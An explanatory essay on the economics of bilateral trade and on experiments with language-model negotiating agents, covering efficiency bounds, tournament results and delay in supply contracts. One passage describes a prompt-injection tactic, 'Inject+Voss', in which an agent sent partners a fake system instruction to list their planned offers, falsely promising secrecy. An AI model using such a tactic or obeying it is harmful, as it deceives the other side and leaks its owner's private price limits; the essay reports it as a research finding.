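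We don't yet know exactly how much of the *first* best the coin toss guarantees. The one-half bound implies at least a quarter, and direct analysis gives more. In July, *Tighter Bounds for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (Jo, 2026) raised the guarantee to 1/π, or 31.8%. In September, *The Power of Simple Mechanisms* (Bei, Wu and Zhou, 2026) raised it to 1/e, or 36.8%. The guarantee can't exceed 43.7%, because in October *An Improved Upper Bound for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (Shang and Chen, 2026) constructed priors for which the coin toss keeps only that much. An earlier upper bound came from a team that used AI to evolve priors on which the coin toss does poorly.

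A fixed price is simpler still. Someone names a price in advance, and the agents trade if both accept it. *Robust Trading Mechanisms* (Hagerty and Rogerson, 1987) showed that this is essentially the only kind of mechanism that makes honesty each agent's best choice whatever the other does. *Welfare Maximization in Bilateral Trade* (Dobzinski and Shaulker, 2026) explains why. Both agents face the same price, and it cannot depend on either agent's report, because that agent would then choose whichever report gave it the best price.

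| | Share of first best, values spread evenly | Share guaranteed for all independent priors |
|---|---|---|
| Second best | 84% | 50% |
| Coin toss | 75% | somewhere from 36.8% to 43.7% |
| Best fixed price | 75% | 0% |

The zero arises because a fixed price produces a trade only when the buyer's value is above it and the seller's is below it. Suppose values run from $0 to $20, and each extra dollar on the price divides the buyer's chance of accepting by 2.72 and multiplies the seller's chance by the same number. Every price then has the same small chance of being acceptable to both agents, so the possible gains are spread evenly over the range, and any one price captures only those near it. No fixed price captures more than 10% of first-best gains, and widening the range to $200 lowers that limit to 1%.

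Such failures occur only when chances for a beneficial sale are extremely rare. In the $20 example, only one meeting in about 23 million could produce one. If the median buyer values the item at least as much as the median seller, any price between the two medians keeps at least half of first-best gains, a result that Hartline credits to Preston McAfee. Some papers report much higher figures for fixed prices because they measure welfare, which is easier to guarantee because it includes what the item is worth to a seller who keeps it. *The Exact Welfare Guarantee of Fixed-Price Bilateral Trade* (2026), for example, derives a guarantee of 73.8% of welfare. If a seller values an item at $99 and a buyer values it at $100, making no sale keeps 99% of welfare but none of the gains.

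Instead of fixing a price, the rules can charge the buyer more than the seller receives and discard the difference. Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker (2026), in *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade*, found that if such rules also make sales at random, they can leave both agents many times better off than any fixed price would for some priors. Over all priors, though, the guaranteed share is still zero, even if the discarded money is counted as a gain. A platform that kept the difference as a fee would therefore face the same limit.

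### Who has to know the prior

A platform can apply the coin toss to every item without knowing anything about the buyers or sellers. Hartline notes that rules based on agents' reported values cannot guarantee any share of the gains unless the designer knows the priors. This is consistent with the revelation principle, because the coordinator in the argument for that principle must know both agents' plans, which depend on the priors.

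The agent that makes the offer has to supply the knowledge. If the $60 seller wrongly believes that buyers' values run up to $200, it asks $130 and never sells. Outside an experiment, nothing ensures that agents working for different firms share a prior. Two agents built on the same model may well make similar guesses about the value of a used bicycle, but each may also have its owner's sales records, and neither knows what the other has seen.

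Good records can partly replace a known prior. According to Bei and colleagues, earlier work has shown that agents who know only a sample of the other side's past values can still get a constant share of first-best gains if the better-placed agent makes the offer. Crawford found that when a designer cannot tell how far ahead the agents reason, only fixed prices, possibly drawn at random, ensure that every agent is honest. When nobody can vouch for the agents' beliefs, a sensible fixed price is probably the safest rule, despite its poor worst case.

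### Values with gaps between them

Competition among many traders can also weaken the impossibility, as can a different initial division of ownership. Both change the agents' situation, while the remaining exceptions concern the agents' own traits and knowledge.

In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, the seller's value is $1 or $4, the buyer's is $0 or $3, and a price of $2 allows every beneficial sale. Neither trader needs extra profit as a reason to be honest, because a $1 seller who claimed to value the item at $4 would never sell, and a $3 buyer who claimed to value it at $0 would never buy. The theorem's proof relies on a series of small lies, from $60 to $61 and so on, which isn't available here because each trader's two possible values are $3 apart.

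Having few possible values does not by itself make fully efficient trade possible. In the example from Myerson's lecture, the seller's value is $0 or $80 and the buyer's is $20 or $100, with equal probability. If they traded whenever the buyer's value was higher, an $80 seller would sell half the time, so a $0 seller could make $40 on average by claiming a value of $80. A $100 buyer could likewise make $40 by claiming a value of $20. To keep them honest, the trading rule must let the $0 seller and the $100 buyer each earn at least $40 on average. Each appears half the time, so this requires an average of $40 per meeting, but trade produces only $35.

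The loss in such cases is modest. Liu, Qin and Wang proved that the second best keeps at least 8/9 of first-best gains if each side has two possible values, and at least 4/5 if one side has two and the other has any finite number. The loss also does not jump when other values become possible. If only a few sellers and buyers had values between those in the $2 example, the $2 price would still capture almost all the gains.

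A wide gap between an agent's possible values helps when both sides know where the gap is. Software agents may sometimes be in this position. For example, a seller's agent might have either a firm outside offer or none, and the buyer's agent might know roughly what such an offer would be. But agents are usually instructed to keep that secret. Restricting prices to whole cents doesn't help, because neighbouring types are then only a cent apart and the rents are almost the same as with continuous values.

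### Correlated values

The theorem assumes that an agent's value tells it nothing about the other agent's value. If the two values are correlated, the rules can use bets to punish lies. For example, suppose an eager seller could gain $15 on average by claiming to be reluctant, and eager sellers face an eager buyer 60% of the time, while reluctant sellers face one 40% of the time. The rules can then require any seller who claims to be reluctant to take a bet that loses $45 if the buyer turns out to be eager and wins $30 if not. On average, a truly reluctant seller breaks even on the bet, but an eager one loses $15, which cancels the gain from lying.

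Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean used such bets in 1988 for values drawn from a finite list. McAfee and Reny (1992), in *Correlated Information and Mechanism Design*, extended the idea to continuous values and identified when it makes information rents arbitrarily small. The bets are harder to arrange between two traders with no outsider, because one trader has to take the other side of the bet and its own report helps decide who wins. McAfee and Reny showed that the two can still trade efficiently if the correlation satisfies certain regularity conditions.

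The bets grow as the correlation weakens. If the two probabilities were 51% and 49%, deterring the same lie would require a bet that loses $382.50 or wins $367.50. Correlation can also increase the loss when the regularity conditions fail. Babaioff and colleagues cite a proof that no voluntary rules with a balanced budget guarantee a constant share of first-best gains across all correlated priors, so the one-half bound depends on independence. *Bilateral Trade with Correlated Values* (2023) shows that if honesty must be best whatever the other agent does, there is no guarantee even for the much easier welfare measure.

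Correlation is very plausible for software agents. Two agents that trade computing time both depend on the prices of electricity and chips. The bets are much less plausible, because the designer has to know the correlation precisely and the agents have to pay when they lose. In the example, an honest reluctant seller loses $45 in 40% of cases, often without selling anything. An owner who tells an agent never to accept a result worse than no deal rules out such bets.

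### Risk aversion and wealth

The theorem assumes that a dollar is worth the same to an agent whether or not it has the item. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2015) gives an example in which a dollar is worth more to an agent that has the item. An agent with m dollars has a utility of m without the item and (1 + θ)m with it, where θ is private and lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the seller has $100 and the buyer has $300. They hold a lottery in which the winner takes the item and all $400, and the seller wins with probability 1/4.

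The seller's expected utility is 1/4 × (1 + θ) × 400, the same as before. The buyer's rises from 300 to 300(1 + θ). Neither agent reports anything, so neither can lie, and no other arrangement would make one agent better off without hurting the other. This kind of efficiency differs from the first best, because the item doesn't always go to the agent with the higher θ. The lottery works because the item makes money more valuable to whoever holds it, so the two agents gain by combining the item and the money.

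Garratt and Pycia prove a general version for risk-averse agents who would pay more for the item if they were richer. Efficient, voluntary trade without outside money is possible for all but one initial division of the money, as long as the agents' private information doesn't affect their utility too much. Agents never stake more than they own in the lotteries, unlike in Crémer and McLean's bets. The result holds for any degree of risk aversion, but the amount of private information it allows shrinks to zero as agents approach risk neutrality. In a later version of the paper, Garratt and Pycia report that realistic degrees of risk aversion allow substantial private information.

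This exception probably matters little for routine trade between software agents. A firm whose agents make thousands of small purchases has good reason to care only about the average result, and no single purchase noticeably changes its wealth. An agent trained to maximise average profit is risk neutral. The exception could matter for an agent with a small fixed budget or one whose owner badly needs a particular deal. Very cautious agents also waste less in ordinary bargaining, because inflating an ask risks losing the deal. Chatterjee and Samuelson found that their sealed-price game approaches full efficiency as traders become extremely risk averse.

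### Many decisions settled together

Two agents that have many similar deals to settle can remove the incentive to exaggerate by limiting how often each can report a high value. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, let each agent report a value for every decision, but require it to report each value as often as the prior predicts. A seller with 100 items, each equally likely to be worth $0 or $80 to it, must claim $80 for exactly 50 of them. Because it can't claim $80 more often, it does best to make those claims for the items it values most.

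Some false reports remain, because the true number of high-value items is rarely exactly 50. On average, about 4% of the reports have to be false with 100 items, and about 0.4% with 10,000. Jackson and Sonnenschein proved that the loss from private information vanishes as the number of independent decisions grows. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrected one of the original paper's bounds on false reports and confirmed the theorem.

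A seller with 53 high-value items has to falsely declare three of them worthless and may sell those three at a loss, even though it gains on the whole batch. *A note on linked bargaining* allows a slightly richer set of reports, which eliminates these unwanted sales in the limit and makes the loss shrink exponentially with the number of deals.

Of all the exceptions, this one seems to suit software agents best. Two companies' purchasing and sales agents could settle thousands of orders in one batch, and a program could easily count the claims. But the decisions have to be independent. If a rise in energy prices makes every order costlier to fill, a supplier's agent that must claim low costs for half of them will lose money through no fault of its own. The ration also has to reflect how often the supplier's costs are really high, which the supplier knows better than anyone and has reason to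 overstate. And if an agent can walk away from individual sales after the batch is settled, it can refuse the ones where it had to claim a low cost, so the ration no longer constrains it.

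## Fifteen thousand price negotiations between language models

Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem limits what two agents can achieve if each does the best it can against the other. Language models may not bargain that way, so finding out how many deals they lose takes experiments. Bergemann and colleagues ran a tournament of 15,000 price negotiations that closely fits the theorem's assumptions. Each was over a single item, the two private values were drawn independently from continuous ranges, and payoffs were in money.

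### The tournament

Five models took part: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and DeepSeek-V3. Each played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, which makes 25 pairings. Every pairing bargained over the same 600 listings from Amazon and the classified-ads site Craigslist. The buyer's limit was above the seller's in 400 of the listings, and no price could benefit both in the other 200.

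The seller posts an asking price, the buyer replies, and they alternate for up to ten rounds. Agents make offers through one software command and send messages through another. Only the offers are binding, so a program can score every outcome without interpreting any text. Each agent knows its own price limit and can look up the item's highest and lowest past prices. The detailed instructions forbid deals at a loss, require the agent to calculate its profit before acting, and recommend an aggressive opening followed by smaller and smaller concessions.

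These are the results for the 400 listings where a deal was possible, averaged over the five opponents. A model's share of the surplus is calculated only from the deals it made.

| | Deals made as buyer | Deals made as seller | Surplus share as buyer | Surplus share as seller | First ask, relative to cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98.0% | 95.6% | 47.2% | 77.0% | 3.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.7% | 91.7% | 44.9% | 72.6% | 2.06 |
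| GPT-4.1 | 94.0% | 95.2% | 34.1% | 57.7% | 2.07 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94.4% | 92.1% | 35.1% | 49.6% | 1.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.4% | 94.9% | 24.3% | 57.6% | 2.14 |

Of the models tested, o3 took the largest share of the surplus and also closed the most deals. As a seller, it opened on average at about three times its cost and then gave up 55% of its remaining margin per round. At those averages, a seller with a cost of $60 would start at $182 and come down to $115 and then $85. Waiting carried no penalty in this tournament, so a high first ask risked little, and the buyer's replies showed how far the seller had to come down. Bergemann and colleagues describe this as price discrimination, because buyers who resisted less paid more. When selling to Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 kept 88% of the surplus, compared with 68% when selling to itself.

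Gemini 2.5 Flash bought in the opposite way. It gave up 67% of its remaining room in each round, so it had only about a ninth left after two rounds, yet it had the lowest deal rate of any buyer. But the tournament included only five models, and only o3 opened so high, so the results can't separate the effect of the opening from the effects of o3's other differences.

### Sales at a loss

In the 200 listings with no possible gain, the right outcome is always no deal. Across all pairings, sellers accepted a loss in 55 of 5,000 negotiations over these listings. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that models have systematic difficulty with the seller's role, but the problem seems narrower in their results for individual pairings, where 50 of the 55 sales were to o3. GPT-4.1 sold to o3 at a loss in 23 of 200 cases (11.5%), Gemini 2.5 Flash in 19 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 7. None of these three sold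 at a loss to any other buyer in these listings.

An owner who tells an agent never to go below $60 therefore can't be sure that it will hold out against a persuasive partner. The wording of the instruction also matters. In early versions of their experiment, Deng and colleagues found that agents tended to treat the minimum price as a target and compromise on it. The agents mostly stopped doing this once the researchers stated repeatedly in the prompt that the minimum was absolute.

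### Newer models

All five models in the tournament date from 2025, and later generations have replaced them. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each negotiated against a program with a hidden limit, degree of urgency and bargaining stance. The program chose its moves using fixed formulas with some randomness, and a language model only put them into words. Because the researchers knew these hidden settings and the formulas, they could calculate how well an agent could have done.

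Each model played 1,800 negotiations, a third of them with no possible deal. Every model closed at least 95% of the possible deals except GPT-4o-mini, an old model included for comparison. Only one of the 13 models made a deal where none should exist, and it did so once in 600 cases. The models' shares of the surplus varied much more, from 52% for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, which closed the most deals, to 69% for Claude Opus 4.6.

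The deal rate measures little here, because even a simple rule can score high on it. An agent that gives up 30% of its remaining room in every round, whatever the other side does, closes 99.9% of possible deals but gets only 39% of the surplus. The program moves towards its limit and never changes its strategy to suit the kind of agent it faces, so a patient partner nearly always gets a deal. The theorem is about two agents that both exaggerate as much as benefits them, a case *TERMS-Bench* doesn't test.

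The models were poor at reading the program they negotiated with. All 13 got less surplus when the program's messages gave accurate hints about its stance than when they gave none. Zhang and colleagues think that warm messages led the models to concede too much. The models' estimates of the program's secrets also failed to improve over ten rounds. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the correct probabilities for those secrets closed only 1% of the gap between its results and those of the calculated best strategy, while telling it the actual secrets closed the whole gap. At least for this model, the shortfall came almost entirely from not knowing the secrets rather than from misjudging their probabilities.

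*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) found similarly high deal rates among 18 models that each ran a simulated business for a year. Of 12,060 completed negotiations with honest suppliers, only 73 ended without a deal, and the model was the one to refuse in 72 of those. This count excludes the 10.9% of negotiations that models opened and never returned to. The models kept between 60% and 81% of the available bargaining range, and Claude Opus 4.7 kept the most. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used cases from an MBA negotiation course and found that GPT-5 matched or outperformed trained business students.

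### The same listings under the best possible rules

Bergemann and colleagues do not calculate the second best for their listings, but it can be calculated from how they drew the private values. For an item with past prices between $100 and $200, they drew the seller's value uniformly from $60 to $90 and the buyer's uniformly from $40 to $210. The Craigslist listings, which make up 60% of the catalogue, all have these proportions because the researchers set each listing's lowest past price at half its posted price.

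As in the uniform case, the second best allows a sale whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least some amount g. A sale with a difference of d adds 2d − 150 to the budget, so the average difference among the sales must be $75. Averaging over all sellers turns this into

g² − 150g + 1,950 = 0, which gives g ≈ 14.4.

The best possible rules therefore block every deal worth less than about $14.40, but still allow 89% of the possible deals and keep 99% of the surplus. The loss is small because most buyers value the item far more than any seller does, and those sales help pay for the others. Items with steadier prices have fewer such buyers. One such item is a hair dryer in an example listing from Bergemann and colleagues, with past prices between $365.49 and $429.99. An item that has always cost $100 is the extreme case.

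| Past prices | Smallest gain at which agents trade | Possible deals made | Surplus kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 to $200 | $14.40 | 89% | 99% |
| $365.49 to $429.99 | $46 | 72% | 92% |
| Always $100 | $10 | 60% | 86% |

The five models closed 93.9% of possible deals on average, more than the second best does for any of these items. They didn't necessarily capture more of the surplus, because the second best gives up only the least valuable deals, while the models may have missed valuable ones too. If the deals they missed were a random sample, the models kept about 94% of the surplus, which is less than the second best for a Craigslist listing, slightly more for the hair dryer, and clearly more for the item with a constant price. Most models closed deals about as often when the buyer's limit was high as when it was low, which hints that the missed deals were not all small.

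The comparison is rough for other reasons too. The agents could see past prices but did not know how the researchers had drawn the limits, so their beliefs about them may have been far from the true prior. The deal rates pool Craigslist and Amazon listings and include a few sales in which one side accepted a loss. The models also faced no penalty for taking ten rounds. In other settings, delay can reduce a deal's value, and *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) measures that loss separately from failed deals.

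### How agents can close more deals than theory allows

The theorem rules out full efficiency only when neither agent could gain by bargaining as if it had a different value. Suppose two agents traded at the midpoint between their true values whenever a deal was possible. The agents that Deng and colleagues studied came fairly close to this, with prices that differed from the midpoint by about 9% of the gap between the two limits. With midpoint pricing, a $60 seller in the $100 to $200 example would sell to 88% of buyers and make $33 per meeting on average. If it bargained exactly as a $90 seller does, it would sell to only 71% of buyers but make $42 per meeting.

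So a $60 seller that bargains like a $60 seller passes up a 28% increase in profit. As long as agents on both sides bargain this way, they can make every beneficial deal without contradicting the theorem. Once sellers imitate more reluctant ones, the deals with $60 to $90 buyers disappear.

Models may pass up this profit because an agent in a single negotiation can't observe how its partner would have treated a different seller. Four of the five models in the tournament opened at roughly twice their cost on average. If one of them did so regularly, a buyer who had seen many of its negotiations could estimate its limit by halving its first ask. Agents in the tournament had no way to collect such records, but a firm that buys from the same model every day could.

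Valley and colleagues found that people who can talk before they bid also do better than an equilibrium allows. McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman, in *Dyadic Processes of Disclosure and Reciprocity in Bargaining*, compared pairs that talked face to face, pairs that exchanged written messages and pairs that could not communicate. They attribute the benefit of communication to disclosure and reciprocity, in which one person reveals something about their value and the other responds in kind. Language models seem to rely less on disclosure. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that models' statements about their own limits were mostly misleading, and in the tournament the models reached agreement through repeated concessions. In both cases, the extra deals depend on partners who do not take full advantage of what the other side discloses or concedes.

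### Whether the extra deals survive better bargainers

Skill alone did not reduce the number of deals in the tournament. When o3 bargained with itself, it closed 99.3% of possible deals. But the buyer in those negotiations accepted 32% of the surplus on average and might have done better by holding out.

Bergemann and colleagues also trained the 8-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions of the open model Qwen3. They first used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to imitate recorded negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1. They then used reinforcement learning, in which it bargained against GPT-4.1 for a reward based partly on its share of the surplus. The table below shows the larger model's results against GPT-4.1. The last column is the product of the first two, which they use to rank models overall.

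| | Deals made | Share of surplus in those deals | Share of all possible surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller, before training | 97.3% | 39.4% | 38% |
| Seller, after fine-tuning | 49.3% | 58.0% | 29% |
| Seller, after reinforcement learning | 99.0% | 40.2% | 40% |
| Buyer, before training | 97.3% | 23.3% | 23% |
| Buyer, after fine-tuning | 71.8% | 44.8% | 32% |
| Buyer, after reinforcement learning | 95.5% | 22.0% | 21% |

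Fine-tuning increased the share per deal in every condition and roughly doubled it in most. It usually lowered the deal rate, but the smaller model, which had been a very weak buyer, closed more deals after fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning largely reversed both effects.

The fine-tuned seller bargained harder but lost half of its possible deals and earned less than before, so its results can't show what a good bargainer would do. The fine-tuned buyer's results are more informative. Its share of the possible surplus rose from 23% to 32%, while GPT-4.1's fell from about 75% to 40%, and more than a quarter of the possible deals failed. As theory predicts, an owner who cared only about profit would choose this buyer over the untrained one, even though the two sides together would earn less.

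Reinforcement learning restored the deals, but this is weak evidence that profit-seeking agents will keep making them. The buyer earned less after this stage than before it, so the training had not found the most profitable strategy. Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which was zero both for walking away and for accepting a loss, so the model never learned to tell the two apart. As a result, the smaller model, when selling to o3-mini, accepted a loss in 6.5% of the cases where no deal could benefit both sides, up from 0.25% after fine-tuning alone. Up to 1.5 of the 2.5 points in the reward also came from using the software correctly and making consistent offers.

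GPT-4.1 stayed the same throughout, so it never learned to respond to a tougher partner. An equilibrium requires both sides to adjust. In the closest experiment to this, Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained buyer and seller together, and total gains fell below those of the untrained pair. In bargaining games with more than two players, *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several language models and statistical agents built to calculate their best move. The statistical agents showed a similar tendency, earning the most with aggressive proposals that the other players often rejected. The people and the language models earned similar totals.

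### What owners have reason to ask for

Owners can also use instructions to change how an agent bargains. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, held a competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. The agents conducted over 180,000 negotiations, including simple sales as well as rental and employment contracts with several issues to settle. A language model scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, meaning firm pursuit of the agent's own interests.

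Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals, but in the contract negotiations that ended in a deal, they earned fewer points than cold agents. Dominant agents took more from each deal but reached fewer deals. One agent, "The Art of the Deal", had instructions to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), other agents walked away from it so often that it struggled to earn much.

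In simple sales, however, dominant agents earned more on average even when Vaccaro and colleagues counted the failed negotiations. An owner with an item to sell therefore has a reason to ask for a more dominant agent, although dominance makes some deals fail that would have benefited both sides. Warm agents also earned more in these sales, and an agent can be both warm and dominant. One successful agent, "Therapist 2.0", had instructions to build rapport above all and then use what it learned to get as much as possible from the deal. These are correlations across prompts that people wrote for one contest, and owners who saw the results could write different prompts for the next one.

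The competition also produced a tactic that undermines the secrecy on which the theorem depends. An agent called "Inject+Voss" sent its partners what looked like a system instruction, asking them to list their planned offers in order and falsely promising that the agent would not see the answers. The agent did very well. A buyer that learns this way that a seller would take $60 can offer just over $60 whenever it values the item more. Every beneficial sale then takes place, but the seller's owner gets almost none of the gain.

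## Supply contracts in which delay costs money

The agents in the price tournament could haggle for ten rounds at no cost, but in many negotiations delay costs money. A shop that waits for stock loses sales, and a factory without orders has idle machines. Private information can then cause delay instead of failed deals. An agent that holds out still gets its deal, but the delay makes the deal worth less.

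Economists describe the cost of waiting with a *discount factor*, the share of a deal's value that remains after one more round of bargaining. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 values $100 in the next round as much as $90 now. The closer the factor is to 1, the more patient the agent.

### Taking turns

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) studied two players who take turns proposing how to divide a fixed sum. A player who rejects a proposal makes the next one, and neither player has private information.

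Suppose a seller with a value of $60 and a buyer with a value of $80 know each other's values. The seller's discount factor, δ_S, is 0.9, and the buyer's, δ_B, is 0.4. If the seller proposes first, it must offer the buyer at least what the buyer could get by refusing and making its own proposal a round later. The buyer's proposal must meet the same condition for the seller. Solving the two conditions together gives the seller, as the first proposer, a share of

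(1 − δ_B) / (1 − δ_B δ_S) = 0.6 / 0.64 = 93.75%.

The seller therefore asks $78.75 and keeps $18.75 of the $20 gain, leaving the buyer $1.25. If the buyer refused, it could gain $3.13 from its own proposal in the next round, but at a discount factor of 0.4 that is also worth $1.25 now, so the buyer accepts. If both discount factors were 0.9, the first proposer would get 53% of the gain.

This buyer loses nearly the whole gain because it is impatient, even though the two sides agree immediately. Each side can work out what would happen after a refusal, so neither has a reason to refuse.

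### What a refusal reveals

Delay appears once the seller does not know what the buyer would pay. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, give formulas for a seller that makes all the offers to a buyer with one of two possible values. Suppose the seller's value is $60, and the buyer's is $100 with a probability of 80% and $80 otherwise. If both sides have a discount factor of 0.9, the equilibrium runs as follows:

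| Round | Asking price | Who accepts | Chance that a buyer who refuses has a value of $80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $83.80 | Three quarters of the $100 buyers | 50% |
| 2 | $82.00 | The other $100 buyers | 100% |
| 3 | $80.00 | The $80 buyers | – |

A buyer that values the contract at $100 gains $16.20 by accepting the first price. It would gain $18 by waiting one round or $20 by waiting two, but after discounting, each of those gains is also worth $16.20. A buyer that values the contract at $80 has to wait for the third price because it would lose money at either of the first two.

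A buyer who values the goods at $100 can claim at no cost to value them at $80, but refusing an offer costs this buyer more than it costs one who does value them at $80. Each refusal therefore lowers the seller's estimate of the buyer's value, and the seller reduces its price.

Delay can remove the incentive to lie, just as a risk of losing the deal can. Myerson's repaired plan removes it by letting some sales fail one time in six. Postponing those sales until they have lost a sixth of their value would have the same effect, which takes a little under two rounds with a discount factor of 0.9. With delay, the agents also don't have to walk away from a deal that they both know would benefit them. In the split-the-difference game with evenly spread values, they have to walk away from such a deal in 7 out of 32 meetings.

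Because of this equivalence, Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem covers losses from delay as well as lost deals, as Ausubel and colleagues point out.

### The Coase conjecture

The seller in the example earns $21.48 per meeting on average. If it could commit to asking $100 forever, it would earn $32, even though the $80 buyers would never buy. It can't make that commitment because, after a refusal, it would rather lower the price than lose the sale, and the buyer knows that.

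Ronald Coase argued in 1972 that this problem would destroy the power of a monopolist that sells a durable good and can change its price often. The same reasoning applies to a seller facing one buyer whose value it doesn't know. When offers follow each other quickly, less value is lost to delay in each round, so the discount factor is closer to 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the seller in the example opens at $80.40 instead of $83.80. It still needs at most three rounds, and the loss from delay falls from 4.3% of the possible gains to 0.4%.

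The *Coase conjecture* generalises this result. As the time between offers shrinks, the seller's first price approaches the lowest value the buyer might place on the good, and agreement comes almost immediately. Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson proved it in 1986 for cases where a deal is certain to benefit both sides by at least some minimum amount. *Bargaining with Binary Private Information* (Dilmé, 2024) gives a simple proof for buyers with two possible values.

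Ausubel and colleagues calculate that, in the two-value case, agreement takes longer when the buyer and seller alternate offers than when the seller makes every offer. A serious offer from the buyer would reveal that it is eager, so it spends most of its turns making offers that the seller is sure to reject. The delay still vanishes as offers become more frequent.

Gul and Sonnenschein (1988), in *On Delay in Bargaining with One-Sided Uncertainty*, showed that under the usual assumptions, bargaining in which one side has private information produces delay only if the time between offers is significant. This makes it hard to explain strikes or long lawsuits by private information. A large difference in patience is another possible explanation. Software agents can exchange offers within seconds, so in theory they have little reason to delay when a deal is certain to benefit both sides.

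### A contract with hidden demand

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Chen Liang and Fasheng Xu tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts. A contract sets a quantity and a total payment. The seller makes each unit for $30, and the buyer resells it for $60. Only the buyer knows whether to expect demand of about 80 units or about 40, and the seller considers both equally likely. The best contract is for 80 units in the first case, with a total gain of about $2,161, and 40 units in the second, with a total gain of about $961.

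Both gains are positive and the seller's cost is public, so everyone knows that a deal can benefit both sides, and the impossibility theorem doesn't apply.

The benchmark is an equilibrium from *Dynamic Bargaining in a Supply Chain with Asymmetric Demand Information* (Feng, Lai and Lu, 2015). Liang and Xu computed it for each set of conditions and extended it to cases in which the buyer makes the first offer. If the seller opens, a high-demand buyer accepts at once, while a low-demand buyer refuses and makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts. If the buyer opens, its first offer reveals its demand and the seller accepts. In equilibrium, agreement takes 1.25 rounds on average.

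A high-demand buyer could get a lower price by pretending that demand is low, but it would then have to order 40 units instead of 80. If the buyer makes the first offer and both discount factors are 0.9, the high-demand buyer makes about $1,137 by being honest and $745 by pretending. If the buyer's factor is 0.4, it makes $338 by being honest and $390 by pretending. In that case, a low-demand buyer has to prove that it isn't pretending, which it can do by ordering about 38 units instead of 40. The smaller order costs it about $3.50, and a high-demand buyer would gain nothing by copying it.

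### Good contracts, slowly reached

In the main part of the experiment, each model negotiated with a copy of itself 240 times, for up to ten rounds each time. The prompts contained both agents' discount factors and payoff formulas but no advice on what to offer. The models included a flagship, a mid-tier model and an older baseline from each provider.

| | Deals made | Rounds | Share of first-best surplus | Share after discounting |
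|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 100.0% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% |
| Mid-tier | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% |
| Baseline | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% |
| All models | 98.9% | 2.98 | 95.4% | 66.2% |
| Equilibrium | 100.0% | 1.25 | 100.0% | 96.4% |

The models reached a deal in nearly every negotiation and mostly chose sensible quantities. Before discounting, they lost 4.6% of the surplus, mostly by ordering the wrong amount, with about a quarter of the loss coming from failed negotiations. Delay cost far more, between 21% and 34% of first-best surplus depending on the discount factors. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, captured 98.7% of the surplus before discounting but only 50.8% after it, because its negotiations averaged 3.75 rounds.

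How much this delay would cost a real firm depends on what happens between rounds. The models needed only seconds per round, and Liang and Xu call the discounted figures a stress test. At an interest rate of 10% a year, a discount factor of 0.9 corresponds to a wait of about 13 months between rounds. It could also mean a 10% chance that the deal falls through before the next round, which is plausible if a manager has to approve every offer while a competitor is also bidding. If two agents can settle everything in a minute, the two extra rounds cost almost nothing.

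Little of the delay seems to come from the signalling that theory describes. When buyers made the first offer, those with high demand asked for 77.8 units on average and those with low demand asked for 41.6, so the seller could usually tell them apart from that offer. In the equilibrium, bargaining ends at that point, but these negotiations took 2.97 rounds on average, mostly because the agents kept haggling over the price. When sellers made the first offer, they proposed 60.5 units on average, about halfway between the best quantities for the two kinds of buyer. In the equilibrium, they would instead offer a contract that only one kind of buyer accepts.

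Models acting as high-demand buyers posed as low-demand ones in 13.8% of their turns, according to a language model that classified their messages and private reasoning. Flagship models did this more than baseline ones. But the models did it least when the buyer was very impatient, which is when it is profitable. Their behavior seems to reflect the general incentive to hide high demand, but not the conditions under which hiding it helps.

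Raising GPT-5.2's reasoning effort from low to high helped a little in Liang and Xu's experiments, shortening negotiations from 2.95 to 2.53 rounds and increasing the discounted share from 70.7% to 78.5%. People may be better at avoiding delay. In Davis and Hyndman's *Private Information and Dynamic Bargaining in Supply Chains* (2021), people negotiated when the supplier's cost could be private, and Liang and Xu report that they reached agreement at high rates and with limited delay.

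### Contracts that lose money

Both agents had instructions not to accept a negative profit, but one side expected to lose money in 19.2% of the contracts between baseline models, compared with 0.6% for mid-tier models and none for flagships.

Two models that don't reason at length before answering caused nearly all of these losses. GPT-4o-mini made a loss-making contract in 36.2% of its deals and Qwen2.5-14B in 20.0%. The third baseline model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, does reason, and it made such contracts in 2.9% of its deals. Because the first two are also the oldest models in the test, the experiment cannot separate the effect of reasoning from that of general progress.

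Most of the errors were simple miscalculations. One low-demand buyer offered $2,400 for 40 units and wrote in its private reasoning that this would leave a small profit. But it would have earned $2,400 only by selling every unit. Because demand might fall short, its expected revenue was $2,160.63, for an expected loss of $239.37. One seller offered 45 units for $900 and claimed that this covered its costs, which were $1,350. Buyers made such mistakes more often than sellers, probably because a seller only has to multiply a quantity by a cost, while a buyer has to average over uncertain demand.

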